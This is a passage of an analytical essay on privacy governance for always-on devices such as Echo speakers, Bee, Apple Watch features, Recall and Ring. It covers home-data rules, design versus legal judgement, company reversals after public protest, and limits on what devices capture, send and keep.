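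A seam also gives power to whoever controls it. Website owners decide how hard to make the puzzles that keep out automated visitors, and Frischmann and Ohm acknowledge that the privacy of a home can help its most powerful member dominate the others. Still, they think losing a seam can do harm even when no information reaches the wrong person. For example, when a school sends a laptop home with a pupil, the school's demands and software rules extend into the evening, and parents find it harder to enforce their own rules. This view of harm goes beyond contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

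Regulators can respond in three ways. They can preserve an existing seam, for example by requiring speakers to keep a wake word as features such as Follow Up Mode weaken it. They can "dis-integrate" products to restore a seam that a company has removed. In the 1990s the US government accused Microsoft of merging its web browser into Windows to disadvantage competitors, and the settlement required Microsoft to publish the interfaces that competitors needed and to let users remove its browser as an option. A similar order could separate Bee from Alexa+, so that a meeting summary from work no longer reached the kitchen speaker. Finally, regulators can reengineer a system by adding a seam where none existed, such as separate storage for visitors' voices. Frischmann and Ohm advise keeping new seams as simple as possible.

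### The home-data rule in the kitchen

Frischmann and Ohm propose a baseline rule that smart devices may not share data about activity inside a private home with anyone outside it, except under narrow conditions. They place the seam at the walls of the house, so devices could sense freely inside, residents could see what crossed the boundary, and only a smaller, separate set of data could ever leave. They also considered placing the seam around each device, but this would in effect stop speakers from picking up sound and robot vacuum cleaners from seeing their surroundings, which would remove most of the reason for owning one.

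The rule has exceptions for communications that a user expressly makes, such as a text message or a food order, and for whatever is strictly necessary to control the home remotely. A company could ask for other data, but the user would have to opt in each time the company wanted it, so consent given during set-up would not cover later requests. The company could not use manipulative design, and might have to check that the user understood the request. Frischmann and Ohm accept that the rule departs sharply from industry practice and would probably need legislation.

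The terms in their essay can be applied to the speaker with a camera on the couple's kitchen counter, although the essay does not analyze a modern cloud-based assistant.

| Function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a timer or switching on a light | Survives | The device can do this without sending data out |
| Messaging a friend or ordering dinner on request | Survives | The user is expressly communicating with an outsider |
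| Turning off the oven from the office | Survives | This is remote control of the home |
| Sending Amazon a picture of the counter for a recipe idea | Needs consent each time | The picture shows activity in the home |
| Giving Amazon a recording to improve speech recognition | Needs consent each time | The company wants the data for its own purposes |
| Checking a suspected wake word on a server | Ends | Audio leaves before anyone has knowingly made a request |
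| Suggesting products from overheard conversation | Ends | This relies on a continuous flow of data |
| Training AI on all requests under terms accepted at set-up | Ends | One-time consent cannot cover future requests |

The entries for surviving functions assume on-device processing. Currently, even a request to message a friend usually sends the user's voice to Amazon first. A company could argue that anyone who says "Alexa" is expressly communicating with Amazon, in which case most of today's service would survive. Frischmann and Ohm would probably disagree, since their example of an express communication is a message to a friend, and they warn that the exception for remote control must not become a loophole for moving everything to the cloud. But a statute would have to settle the point explicitly, because the entire business model depends on it.

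Under the stricter reading, the dinner guest gains a lot. If the assistant misheard "I messed up," it might still turn on the light, but the recording would stay in the house. The assistant could remember that someone likes Thai food, provided the memory stayed there too. Someone who can't easily reach a light switch would keep the function they most need. The household would lose some convenience, because the assistant would have to keep asking permission during a conversation that repeatedly used the camera.

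The cleaner gains much less, because the rule protects people inside the home from companies outside it but does little to protect them from each other. If looking in through the camera counts as remote control, the account holder can still watch the cleaner from the office. A strict reading might allow the account holder to check the oven but not to watch a person, though a camera pointed at the oven will often show people too.

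Emergencies are another gap. If the speaker detects a smoke alarm while the couple are out, no user has asked it to send anything, and an alert is not obviously remote control. An unconscious resident can't answer a request for consent. Langheinrich quotes the engineer Peter Cochrane making a similar point about medical records after a road accident. Legislators could add an exception for emergencies, but someone would have to define an emergency in terms a device can detect.

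### Judgement and code

That difficulty is an example of a general objection. In *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014), Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes examined the draft of what became Article 25 and asked whether engineers could translate data protection law into software that enforces it. They concluded that this was the wrong way to read the duty. Legal rules contain terms such as "necessary" and "fair", whose meaning depends on the circumstances. Whether the manager may record the client meeting could depend on the purpose, on what the client knows, and on whether written notes would do as well. Koops and Leenes thought it more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who build and run systems.

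Prifti and colleagues use the term hardcoding for rigid rules that apply in every context, and softcoding for rules that respond to context and leave people more choice. Speed bumps are hardcoded, so they slow an ambulance as well as a reckless driver. Of the papers they reviewed, 41 used hardcoding, 28 softcoding and 32 both. They argue that design can be criticised as rigid mainly when it forces users to comply with a rule. Design can also leave room for judgement, for example by giving people clearer information or more options. A meeting recorder that stays off until every participant has pressed a button gives them a moment to ask whether the recording is lawful, but does not determine the answer.

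This is a good reply, but only for people who are free to use that moment. Prifti and colleagues point to cookie banners, which ask for consent so often that people stop reading them. They also note that even well-informed people may lack the time or money to act on what they know. An employee who would have to refuse in front of a manager and a client has another reason to accept.

AI models can now interpret context far better than the software of 2014 could. A recorder might pause when it detects that an employee has begun to describe an illness. That would weaken the claim that software can't exercise judgement, but the company that trained the model would be deciding in private what counts as sensitive, which is the kind of hidden policy choice Mulligan and Bamberger warn about.

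Hard limits therefore work best for rules with few legitimate exceptions. A ban on using accidental kitchen recordings for advertising needs little interpretation, and a device can enforce it by never sending them. Whether to record a meeting depends more on circumstances, so a pause control that all participants can use works better, as long as they can refuse recording without negative consequences. The home-data rule combines a hard default with exceptions that require a decision, and it is weakest where a device would have to interpret those exceptions alone.

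Tien raises a different objection to governments regulating through architecture. People often work out norms such as privacy by living with a new technology and arguing about it, and a government that fixes the design too early can distort that process. Families may not yet have decided what a kitchen assistant should remember. But norms would not develop undisturbed without government rules either, because Amazon's defaults also influence what families regard as normal. A design rule with a fixed review date would reduce the risk of distortion, because legislators would have to reconsider the rule after people had lived with the technology for a few years.

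## Whether design choices can steer deployment

Mulligan and Bamberger's rules, Article 25 and the home-data rule all assume that design decisions affect how always-on systems end up working in kitchens and offices. That assumption is an argument with four premises:

1. Design changes what people do with a system.
2. The important choices are still open when outsiders can influence them.
3. Whoever makes the choices has a reason to choose well, or has to.
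4. The choices last after the sale.

Each premise can fail separately. If design made no difference to behaviour, a dinner guest would be no safer with one smart speaker than with another. If outsiders could never influence a design choice in time, they could only complain about it afterwards. If a company had no reason to choose well, it would still steer deployment through design, but towards its own interests. If a protection didn't last, it would cover the guest only until the next update.

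A design choice counts as steering deployment if it changes what people deploy, where they deploy it, or whom it senses. Selling a speaker without a camera counts, but rewriting the privacy notice for the same speaker counts only if some owners respond by unplugging the speaker or moving it out of the kitchen.

### Low bridges and account permissions

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) makes the best-known argument that technical design can settle questions of power and authority. Its famous example is about two hundred overpasses over Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses specified low bridges so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. Poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, would find it hard to reach the public park at Jones Beach.

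Joerges (1999) showed in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is probably wrong. The evidence for Moses's intention rests on two conversations that a biographer reported decades later. American parkways already excluded buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have admitted them whatever the height of the bridges. Black families could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, and Jones Beach stayed white anyway. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

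Joerges concludes that buildings and machines get their power from authorization, the accepted rules about who may use them, and only rarely from their shape. But shape has some effect of its own. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), the sociologist Bruno Latour questions what it means for a bridge to "embody" a policy, but notes that trucks and buses still regularly hit the overpasses. Even if officials quickly repealed a ban on buses, the low bridges would remain.

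Winner's argument doesn't depend on the bridges. After Californian farms adopted a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, apparently without anyone intending it. The harvester shows that adopting a machine can reorganize an industry, but the case for governance by design requires evidence that a different version of the same machine would have had different effects. The historian David Noble's work on two kinds of automated machine tool comes closer to showing this. The tools had similar components, but a factory's choice between them affected the balance of power between managers and workers.

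Recording wearables differ in a comparable way. According to *AI wearables can listen and watch* (Shivam, 2026), Amazon's Bee takes notes on a whole session, while Live Rewind, a feature of Apple's newest watch, shows a text snippet of the previous 15 seconds, and only after the wearer double-presses a button. Both products use microphones and speech recognition. After a dinner, a Bee could hold notes on hours of a guest's conversation, while Live Rewind might show a sentence or two. This difference is between features rather than companies, because the same Apple watch can also summarize conversations.

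Authorization also matters, and on a connected device it is often part of the design. For example, the software may let the account holder, but not the cleaner, access the kitchen camera. In the office, authority comes mostly from outside the device, so a pause button on the meeting recorder helps employees only if they can press it without risking reprisal.

Design can therefore change behaviour, as the MIT experiment with digital wallets also suggests, but a button cannot override a manager's authority.

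### Too early to know, too late to change

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, examines a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the later difficulty to groups that gather around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct control.

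The first half of the dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, doesn't fit always-on systems well. Weiser's warning about rogue devices and Langheinrich's protections for visitors were both in print by 2001, so companies that put microphones in kitchens years later can't claim they didn't know about the risk to guests. Other effects were harder to predict, such as how well AI models would turn hours of overheard conversation into searchable notes.

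A company can also learn a lot before launch. Dhananjay Yadav, whose company NeoSapien makes a recording pendant, told Shivam that companies should test wearables with people sitting across from the wearer, not only with customers. Such a test would cost little and might quickly show whether those people notice the recording and feel able to object.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, offer another way to get early knowledge. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses, to see how it led people to new meanings of privacy. They propose a modest form of anticipation based on what people say about a real device instead of on forecasts. People who comment online don't represent everyone, but a company could learn from them while a product is still rare.

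Entrenchment, the second half of the dilemma, also looks different for connected devices. Replacing two hundred bridges would take years, whereas Amazon can change millions of speakers with an update. Habits, revenue and public expectations are harder to change than software. Lauren Hendry Parsons of the Mozilla Foundation, a digital rights non-profit, told TechRadar that everyone on a recorded call could give informed consent only if recording had become so standard that everyone expected it. By then, Parsons argued, people would have accepted constant surveillance as normal.

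Winner thought that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. With always-on systems, that freedom returns whenever a company adds a major feature. Alexa+, for example, reopened questions about storage, memory and consent that the original Alexa had seemed to settle.

But a company can remain free to change a design for years without giving outsiders any say in it. Amazon could change the Echo's wake-word threshold at any time, but guests in homes that have one have no say in the setting. Genus and Stirling note a similar criticism of public consultations about new technology, that they often have little influence because the people in charge have already made the key commitments elsewhere.

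The ethicist Wendell Wallach has argued for "upstream" governance, or controlling how developers create and introduce a technology before it becomes entrenched. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that opposes such early regulation, says the proposal basically restates Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge's own remedies relied less on foresight and included keeping several technical options available, making systems less sensitive to mistakes, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. For example, a household can get rid of an Alexa speaker more easily if its lights and oven work without it.

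### What companies changed after protest

Several companies have changed always-on products after the public objected. These cases aren't representative, because companies that ignore their critics get less news coverage, but they help distinguish changes in deployment from changes in presentation.

Microsoft originally planned to require owners of its Xbox One games console to keep Kinect, a sensor with a camera and microphones, connected at all times. Some people disliked that it could watch and listen to a living room when nobody was using it. In August 2013, three months before the console went on sale, Microsoft dropped the requirement. Graft (2013) described this as the latest of several policy reversals. *Xbox One will work without Kinect* (Hing, 2013) quotes a Microsoft executive conceding that in some situations people "just may not be comfortable".

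But eWeek's *Microsoft Nixes Xbox One Kinect Requirement* pointed out that Microsoft still planned to ship a Kinect with every console. The 2013 change therefore passes the test only in homes where the owner unplugged the sensor. Visitors who disliked the sensor depended on the owner to unplug it.

Deployment changed much more in 2014, when Microsoft began selling the console without Kinect. Xbox Wire's *Delivering More Choices for Fans* (2014), a post by the head of Xbox, announced that this version would cost $399 from June 9. The post attributed the decision to customer feedback, but also said that more than 80 per cent of owners were actively using Kinect, averaging 120 voice commands per console each month.

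Price explains Microsoft's decision to sell the Xbox One without Kinect better than privacy does. The console with Kinect cost $499, and Fortune (2014) noted that the cheaper version without it matched the price of Sony's PlayStation 4, which GamesIndustry.biz said had been outselling the Xbox One. Microsoft had already let owners unplug the sensor in response to protests, and it later stopped including the sensor with every console because of competition. The change affected guests in the living room the same way whatever the motive. *Microsoft Has Finally Killed the Kinect Xbox Sensor* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that Microsoft stopped making Kinect in 2017 after years of limited interest from game developers. Making the sensor optional probably reduced that interest further, since developers could no longer count on every player having one.

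Microsoft faced a similar protest in 2024 over Recall, a Windows feature that saves a screenshot every few seconds so users can search for what they have seen. Microsoft announced it on May 20 for a new range of computers and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers soon showed that other software on the computer could read the saved history. On June 7 Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption and a check that the user was present. It then postponed the release, and Recall reached the general public in April 2025, still opt-in.

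Recall passes the test more clearly than the first Kinect change, because a computer now saves no history unless its user opts in. How much difference this makes depends on how many users do. The change also does less to protect people who write to those users. If someone sends a disappearing message to a user who has opted in, Recall may keep a picture of it. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal, whose developer had no part in Recall, began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, partly to prevent this.

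In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl. The owner of a lost dog uploads a photograph, and nearby Ring cameras search their footage for the dog. Many viewers thought the same network could just as easily be used to find people. Ring turns the feature on by default and says Search Party has found more than a dog a day, according to TechRadar's *Ring cuts ties with controversial police tech company* (2026).

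Within days of the backlash to its Super Bowl ad for Search Party, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies surveillance technology to police. But Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). In a statement quoted in KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026), Ring said it cancelled because of the time and resources the project needed. It also said that the integration had never launched and that no customer's videos had gone to Flock.

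The cancellation prevented a new use of Ring's cameras, so it counts as steering if protest was the real reason. It did not change the feature in the advertisement, which stayed on by default. Ring also kept Familiar Faces, which recognises people known to the owner and sends alerts about them. AppleInsider says this recognition happens on the device, which limits what Amazon receives but doesn't help a visitor who doesn't want to be recognised. Public anger had a larger effect outside Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that several cities had suspended or ended their own contracts with Flock.

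Meta's smart glasses have a light that shows when the camera is recording. Shivam reports that Meta made the light larger and added a blinking pattern after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns that people nearby might not get adequate notice. Some wearers found ways to cover the light, and by September 2026 the glasses disabled the camera if they did. The larger light mostly changed presentation, because someone who notices it on a train may have nowhere else to sit. Disabling the camera changed deployment a little, by making some secret filming harder.

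Meta may go further by removing the camera. Shivam relays a report that it is preparing camera-free glasses, codenamed Luna. Wearers couldn't film anyone with them, but the glasses would reportedly keep their microphones, speakers and AI, so they could still transcribe a nearby conversation. And unless Meta also withdraws its models with cameras, the wearer will decide whether people nearby are exposed to a camera.

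In these cases, companies made their biggest concessions before customers had the product. Microsoft changed the Kinect requirement and Recall's default before release, and Ring cancelled the Flock integration before launch. Ring kept Search Party, which was already running. Collingridge's dilemma would predict this, but a handful of well-known cases can't establish how common this pattern is.

### Profit, reputation, competition and law

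Companies can make money from the data that always-on systems collect. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* says that Amazon and other technology companies have typically used voice commands to personalise advertising, and that Amazon also wants them to train Alexa+. Amazon has been under pressure to make Alexa profitable. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Alexa lost $25 billion over several years up to 2021.

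Reputation gives companies a reason to hold back, but mainly where the public can see what a product does. An analyst in Security Boulevard's *Amazon’s Ring Scraps Law Enforcement Integration Amid Surveillance Conflagrations* (2026) said that the Super Bowl advertisement "made visible what was already in the product". Ring had announced both Search Party and the Flock partnership the year before. Cameras also attract more criticism than microphones, which may be why Meta's reported plan removes only the camera. A company worried about its reputation could make its sensing less noticeable, which would leave bystanders worse off.

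Competition helps bystanders when their interests match those of buyers. Xbox buyers wanted a cheaper console, and their guests happened to benefit. More often the interests differ, since someone who buys a recording wristband wants it to catch every word, including other people's. At work the customer is the employer, so a company selling meeting recorders has little commercial reason to make it easy for employees to refuse recording, unless they have a say before the purchase.

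Law can constrain companies that reputation and competition don't affect, and it can place the same burden on all of them, so that the most careful company doesn't lose customers to the others. But the result depends on what the law requires. LG complies with wiretapping laws by asking television owners to warn their visitors, according to TechRadar, and the televisions can still record.

Political pressure without a binding rule has a weaker record. Senator Markey's office (2026) says he wrote several letters urging Ring to stop adding facial recognition to its doorbells. The feature, Familiar Faces, was still active after the Flock cancellation. Penalties don't guarantee good choices either. US regulators penalised Amazon in 2023 over children's Alexa recordings, and less than two years later Amazon removed one of Alexa's strongest privacy settings.

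### The Echo setting that disappeared

That setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", let some Echo speakers process requests on the device, so the audio never went to Amazon. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* dates the option to 2021. Amazon still received a text transcript of each command, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, so the setting was less private than its name suggests. But a voice can reveal someone's identity, age or mood in a way that text may not.

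Amazon ended the option on March 28, 2025, about two weeks after emailing the customers who used it. It moved them to the "Don't save recordings" setting, where Amazon receives their audio but doesn't keep it. The Conversation (2025) pointed out that customers with this setting also lose Alexa's personalisation features.

Amazon told customers that its new generative AI features relied on cloud processing. It also said that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers used the old setting, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. That low figure is poor evidence that people didn't want the setting, because it worked on only three models, only in the United States and only in English, and customers had to find it and turn it on. The percentage also seems to include customers whose speakers never offered it.

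This change passes the test for steering, but it steered deployment in the wrong direction. The speaker stayed in the same place and its owner did nothing, but the audio of each request now left the house. If the speaker mistook a guest's "I messed up" for "Alexa", Amazon would now receive audio of the guest's voice, whereas before the change it might have received the words as text.

Updates can also strengthen protections, even for owners who never open a settings menu. But the features that make a product easy to correct also make its protections easy to remove. Collingridge wanted decisions to stay reversible so that society could fix its mistakes, but on an Echo, Amazon holds the power to reverse them.

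Hardware limits are more durable than software ones. An Xbox One without a Kinect can't start recording video of the living room after an update, because it has no camera. Glasses without a camera couldn't take pictures either, but they might still record sound.

For software, a law could let companies strengthen privacy protections remotely but forbid them to weaken those protections on devices already in use. Requiring only the owner's consent would give guests no say. A drawback of the stricter rule is that Amazon would have had to maintain an old speech system for a small number of smart speakers, perhaps for many years. The law would also need an exception for security repairs that make some loss of function unavoidable.

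### Determinism and early design

Winner rejects naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own internal logic and then shapes society to fit it. A better determinist argument is that some technologies work only under particular social arrangements. Friedrich Engels thought that cotton mills required strict authority whoever owned them, because the steam engine set the pace. Winner thinks the atom bomb does require a rigid chain of command. Other technologies are strongly compatible with an arrangement but don't require it. Advocates of solar power, for example, claimed only that it suited local democracy.

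This distinction helps with always-on systems. A speaker that answers to its name has to listen all the time, whatever its design, but not every useful function requires sending raw audio to a company. Amazon explained the end of the Echo setting as a practical necessity, but its speakers had been transcribing speech locally since 2021 and could have sent the text to a larger model in the cloud. Apple processes Live Rewind on the watch. Cloud processing may well give better answers, so it is strongly compatible with a good assistant.

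Winner also warns that claims of practical necessity tend to crowd out moral reasons, because anyone who objects is told that this is "no way to run a railroad". An employee who questions the meeting recorder might be told that the team can't work without its notes. Teams held meetings without recorders for a long time, so the employee could reasonably ask for evidence that the notes are necessary.

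A determinist could accept that critics improved Recall and the Xbox but point out that always-on sensing keeps spreading. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) lists wearables from Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon that record or transcribe, and mentions dozens of other companies with pendants, rings and similar products. This is the best evidence for the determinist view. Protest and redesign have affected how particular products sense people, but have had much less visible effect on how many such products companies sell.

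Advocates of early design can reply that where the devices send audio matters more to a guest than how many devices there are. Ten kitchens with speakers that send audio to Amazon would expose more visitors' voices to the company than a hundred kitchens with speakers that keep it in the house. These advocates also don't need to predict every effect. Winner compares new technologies to legislation, because both create rules that people may live under for generations, and legislators also have to act without knowing everything. Microsoft's Recall supports this view, since less than three weeks of criticism before release changed the default for every later user.

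This reply works for decisions about features. Winner separates these from decisions about whether to adopt a technology at all, where early design helps less. Designing a better recorder doesn't settle whether the manager should record the client meeting.

The weakest of the four premises is that whoever makes the choices has a reason to choose well. Design does change behaviour, and important choices come up again with each new feature. The premise that design choices last failed in the Echo case largely because Amazon's interests had changed. With different interests, Amazon could have extended the setting to more of its speakers instead of removing it. In none of these cases did a company, without legal pressure, give up data it was already profiting from to protect people who weren't its customers. Microsoft made its main concessions over products it had not yet released or could sell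 more cheaply, and Ring gave up an integration that had never launched.

The premise also allows for compulsion, and a legal duty could give Amazon a reason to act that the market doesn't. To help the dinner guest, the duty would have to limit what the speaker can send. If it required only a notice, Amazon could comply by asking the couple to warn their friends, as LG asked its customers to do.

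## Limits on what a device captures, sends and keeps

Data minimisation means collecting, sending and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. A legal duty that limited what a kitchen speaker can send would be one form of it. Designers can apply data minimisation at four points. A capture limit stops a sensor from picking something up, for example by cutting its power. A transfer limit keeps data on the device. A retention limit deletes data after a set time. An inference limit restricts what the system may conclude from its data, such as whether a person sounds depressed.

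Strict limits on what a device captures make limits on what it sends and keeps easier to maintain. A device with no camera needs no rule about deleting video, whereas a company that keeps transcripts can run new software over them years later. Makers also tend to advertise the limit they are strictest about. For example, Amazon emphasises that its Bee recorders never store audio, but that promise doesn't cover transcripts.

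### Capture

The microphone button on an Echo is the strongest limit on capture among these products. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, pressing it disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light. While the power is disconnected, a software update can't make the microphones record. But the speaker also stops responding to voice, so a couple who press the button to protect a dinner guest can't set timers by voice while they cook.

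Designers can also choose a sensor that reveals less. NewsBricks reports that Echo Time, a bedside clock Amazon announced in October 2026, uses radar to track a sleeper's breathing and sleep stages, and wakes them during lighter sleep. Radar is less intrusive than a camera because it doesn't photograph the bedroom. But breathing and sleep stages are still health information, and the clock also runs Alexa, which needs a microphone. Another device in the same range, the Echo Show 16, has a 13-megapixel camera with night vision.

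Apple's Live Rewind limits the transfer and retention of sound rather than its capture. The watch shows text only when the wearer presses a button, but that text covers the previous 15 seconds of speech, so the microphones must already be running. Apple says the sound goes into a protected buffer in the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot read, and that the watch deletes it after processing.

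Siri Recap, a related feature that summarises conversations through the day, captures far more, as Bee does. The wearer can restrict it to certain times or places, such as "only at work". It favours speech long and clear enough to belong to the wearer's own conversation, which helps protect strangers at the next restaurant table but not a friend eating with the wearer. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna (2026) respects the engineering but doubts that chip design can fix the whole problem, and notes that Recap runs silently.

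### Transfer

Echo speakers do little to limit what they send once they detect a wake word, especially since Amazon removed the setting that let some models keep audio on the device.

Live Rewind does all its processing, including speech recognition, on the watch and the paired iPhone. The text goes to Apple's servers only if the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

In Siri Recap, the watch encrypts the sound and passes it to the iPhone, whose own Secure Exclave transcribes it and condenses the transcript. Apple says the condensed version should be less than half as long, without filler words or anything that suggests tone. The phone sends this text to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers with some context, which can include calendar data and labels such as "home" or "work". The servers write a summary and return it. They receive the substance of what the guest said but never the guest's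 voice. Frischmann and Ohm's rule on data leaving the home would probably require consent for each such transfer.

Bee relies on encryption more than on keeping data at home. Bee engineer Steve Korshakov explained the system in a talk published as AI Engineer's *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026). The wearer's phone creates and stores the encryption key. The phone checks what software Amazon's server is running, then shares the key so that the server can work on the wearer's data while the phone is offline. Copies of the key in the server's memory expire after seven days. Korshakov's team rejected a 24-hour limit because it would interrupt the agent's work for anyone who went a day without opening their phone.

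Amazon advertises that it encrypts Bee's transcripts "with keys only you control". This overstates the customer's control, because Amazon's servers hold working copies for up to a week. Amazon's staff can't necessarily read these copies, but the customer has to trust the software that holds them.

### Checking a server from outside

Apple and Amazon both use servers because phones and watches can't run the largest AI models. In theory, a server could compute on data without decrypting it, but *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, says this technique doesn't yet scale to large language models, so the server has to see the text. With an ordinary cloud service, customers can't verify the company's claim that it doesn't keep a copy.

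Private Cloud Compute is meant to replace some of that trust with checks. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the main steps:

1. Apple publishes a "measurement" of all the software the servers run, a kind of digital fingerprint, in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit.
2. Before sending anything, the customer's device asks a server for cryptographic proof of which software it is running. This is called attestation.
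3. The device encrypts its request so that only servers whose software matches the log can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
4. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logging, and every restart makes anything left on its data drive unreadable.
5. Apple publishes the software itself so that researchers can look for ways it might leak or keep data.

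Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it, so a server can run a new version before outsiders can inspect it. To encourage inspection, Apple provides a version that researchers can run on a Mac and, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, offers rewards for finding serious flaws. Trail of Bits called the design exceptional.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to check whether it followed the published design. The software did use the published protocol, and the answers they received didn't depend on earlier requests, as they would expect if the servers kept nothing. But Apple's releases don't let researchers rebuild the finished programs from source code to confirm that the two match. Deletion also depends on the server's software, because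 encryption can't make a server delete data it has already decrypted.

The team found several differences between Apple's documents and the running service. "One-time" tokens, which show that a device may use the service, worked between two and five times. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. Neither flaw exposed the contents of anyone's request, but public inspection is supposed to prevent such discrepancies. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation without changing the checks.

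Husain and Nguyen (2026) raise a more basic problem in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't prove what the program does. They built a small imitation of Apple's system and used it to run two programs on 27 photographs. Both programs were in the log, passed the same checks and returned identical images. But one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind used to train AI models, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

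Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this, and they didn't test its real servers. Their experiment also leaves out Apple's main defence, which is that outsiders could read the published software and might find the hidden step. The public log therefore makes cheating discoverable if someone competent checks the relevant part of the software. That is considerably better than an unsupported promise, but it doesn't prove that a server deletes the data it receives.

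The checks also cover only what goes to Private Cloud Compute. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) listed messaging data and location among the information Siri sent to other Apple servers, though that research predates the current Siri. Apple lets customers export a report of requests their devices sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those from a watch. After a dinner, a wearer can use the report to check what left the phone, but the guest can't.

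Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA chips, and that the full set of protections would be phased in over the summer. Apple still approves all the software, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent suppliers, but customers must trust more companies than before.

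Bee copies part of this approach. Its servers appear in a public log, and a separate group within Amazon controls the signing keys so that Bee's engineers can't secretly change the software. But Bee shows its full audit material only to selected security firms. It also has to protect much more data, because its servers keep a lasting record of the wearer's life, while Private Cloud Compute is supposed to delete each request.

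### Retention

Live Rewind has the shortest retention period. Its text disappears about 30 seconds after the watch's display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

Siri Recap's time limit is less clear. Shivam reports that Apple deletes unsaved summaries after seven days. Apple promises on its support page to delete summaries "if you take no action", but then says they "can be set to" delete after up to seven days, which sounds like a setting someone has to choose. Either way, the wearer can save a summary indefinitely or export it to another app, where the seven-day limit doesn't apply.

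Echo owners can have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio after processing but still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last interaction in that conversation, unless the owner deletes it sooner. Even after deletion, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did, which products the owner searched for and what the owner told Alexa to remember. It may also keep using systems it trained on the deleted data.

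Bee's free plan includes 14 days of storage and no access to transcripts. Bee Pro, at $11.99 a month, provides transcripts and unlimited storage. The wearer's plan therefore determines how long Bee stores data, and a dinner guest has no way of knowing which plan the host has. The host also decides whether to delete transcripts and summaries, which ETV Bharat reports wearers can do at any time.

### Inference

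Apple builds some inference limits into Siri Recap. It doesn't identify speakers or label them as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", and it tries to leave out financial details, identity numbers and passwords. Apple warns that the filter may miss some sensitive information, and names spoken aloud can still appear in the summary. Leaving out labels also helps less at a small dinner, where the hosts will know who it was if a summary mentions that somebody is leaving their job.

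Bee, by contrast, reports on moods and relationships and looks for themes that recur across conversations. Because Bee can also feed Amazon's shopping suggestions, a guest who praises a brand of wine could influence what Amazon shows the host.

Cameras also allow a device to identify people by their faces. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* describes visual ID, an optional feature that turns images of a customer's face into a numerical profile so that an Echo can recognise the customer. The customer can delete this profile. But to find a familiar face, the device presumably has to examine every face in view, including those of guests and cleaners.

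Dhananjay Yadav of NeoSapien told Shivam that agreeing to a transcript, to emotion analysis and to AI training are "different permissions". The client in the office meeting might accept written notes but not a report on how nervous they sounded. A recorder could offer these as separate settings, but outsiders would struggle to verify that the settings work. Researchers could search published software for a program that detects emotions, but a general language model can judge mood from a transcript without one. The more dependable limit is to remove evidence of emotion first, as Apple tries to do by stripping out signs of tone before the text leaves the phone.

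### A week after dinner

Suppose the friend mentions over dinner that they have stopped drinking and are looking for a new job. The table lists what each design would still hold seven days later if the hosts had used it that evening. The entries are based on the assumptions that the features work as their makers describe and that, when an Echo wakes by mistake, Amazon's server also takes the sound for the wake word.

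| Design and setting | What remains after seven days |
|---|---|
| Echo with microphones off, or with no false wake-up | Nothing from the conversation |
| Echo, one false wake-up, recordings saved | A few seconds of audio and a transcript of them |
| Echo, one false wake-up, recordings not saved | The transcript, for about three more weeks |
| Live Rewind, used once and not saved | Nothing |
| Live Rewind, used once and saved | The text of up to 15 seconds of talk |
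| Siri Recap, not saved, seven-day deletion on | Nothing, though the summary existed until then |
| Siri Recap, saved | A short summary, until the wearer deletes it |
| Bee, free plan | A summary, for another seven days |
| Bee Pro | A full transcript and a summary, with no time limit |

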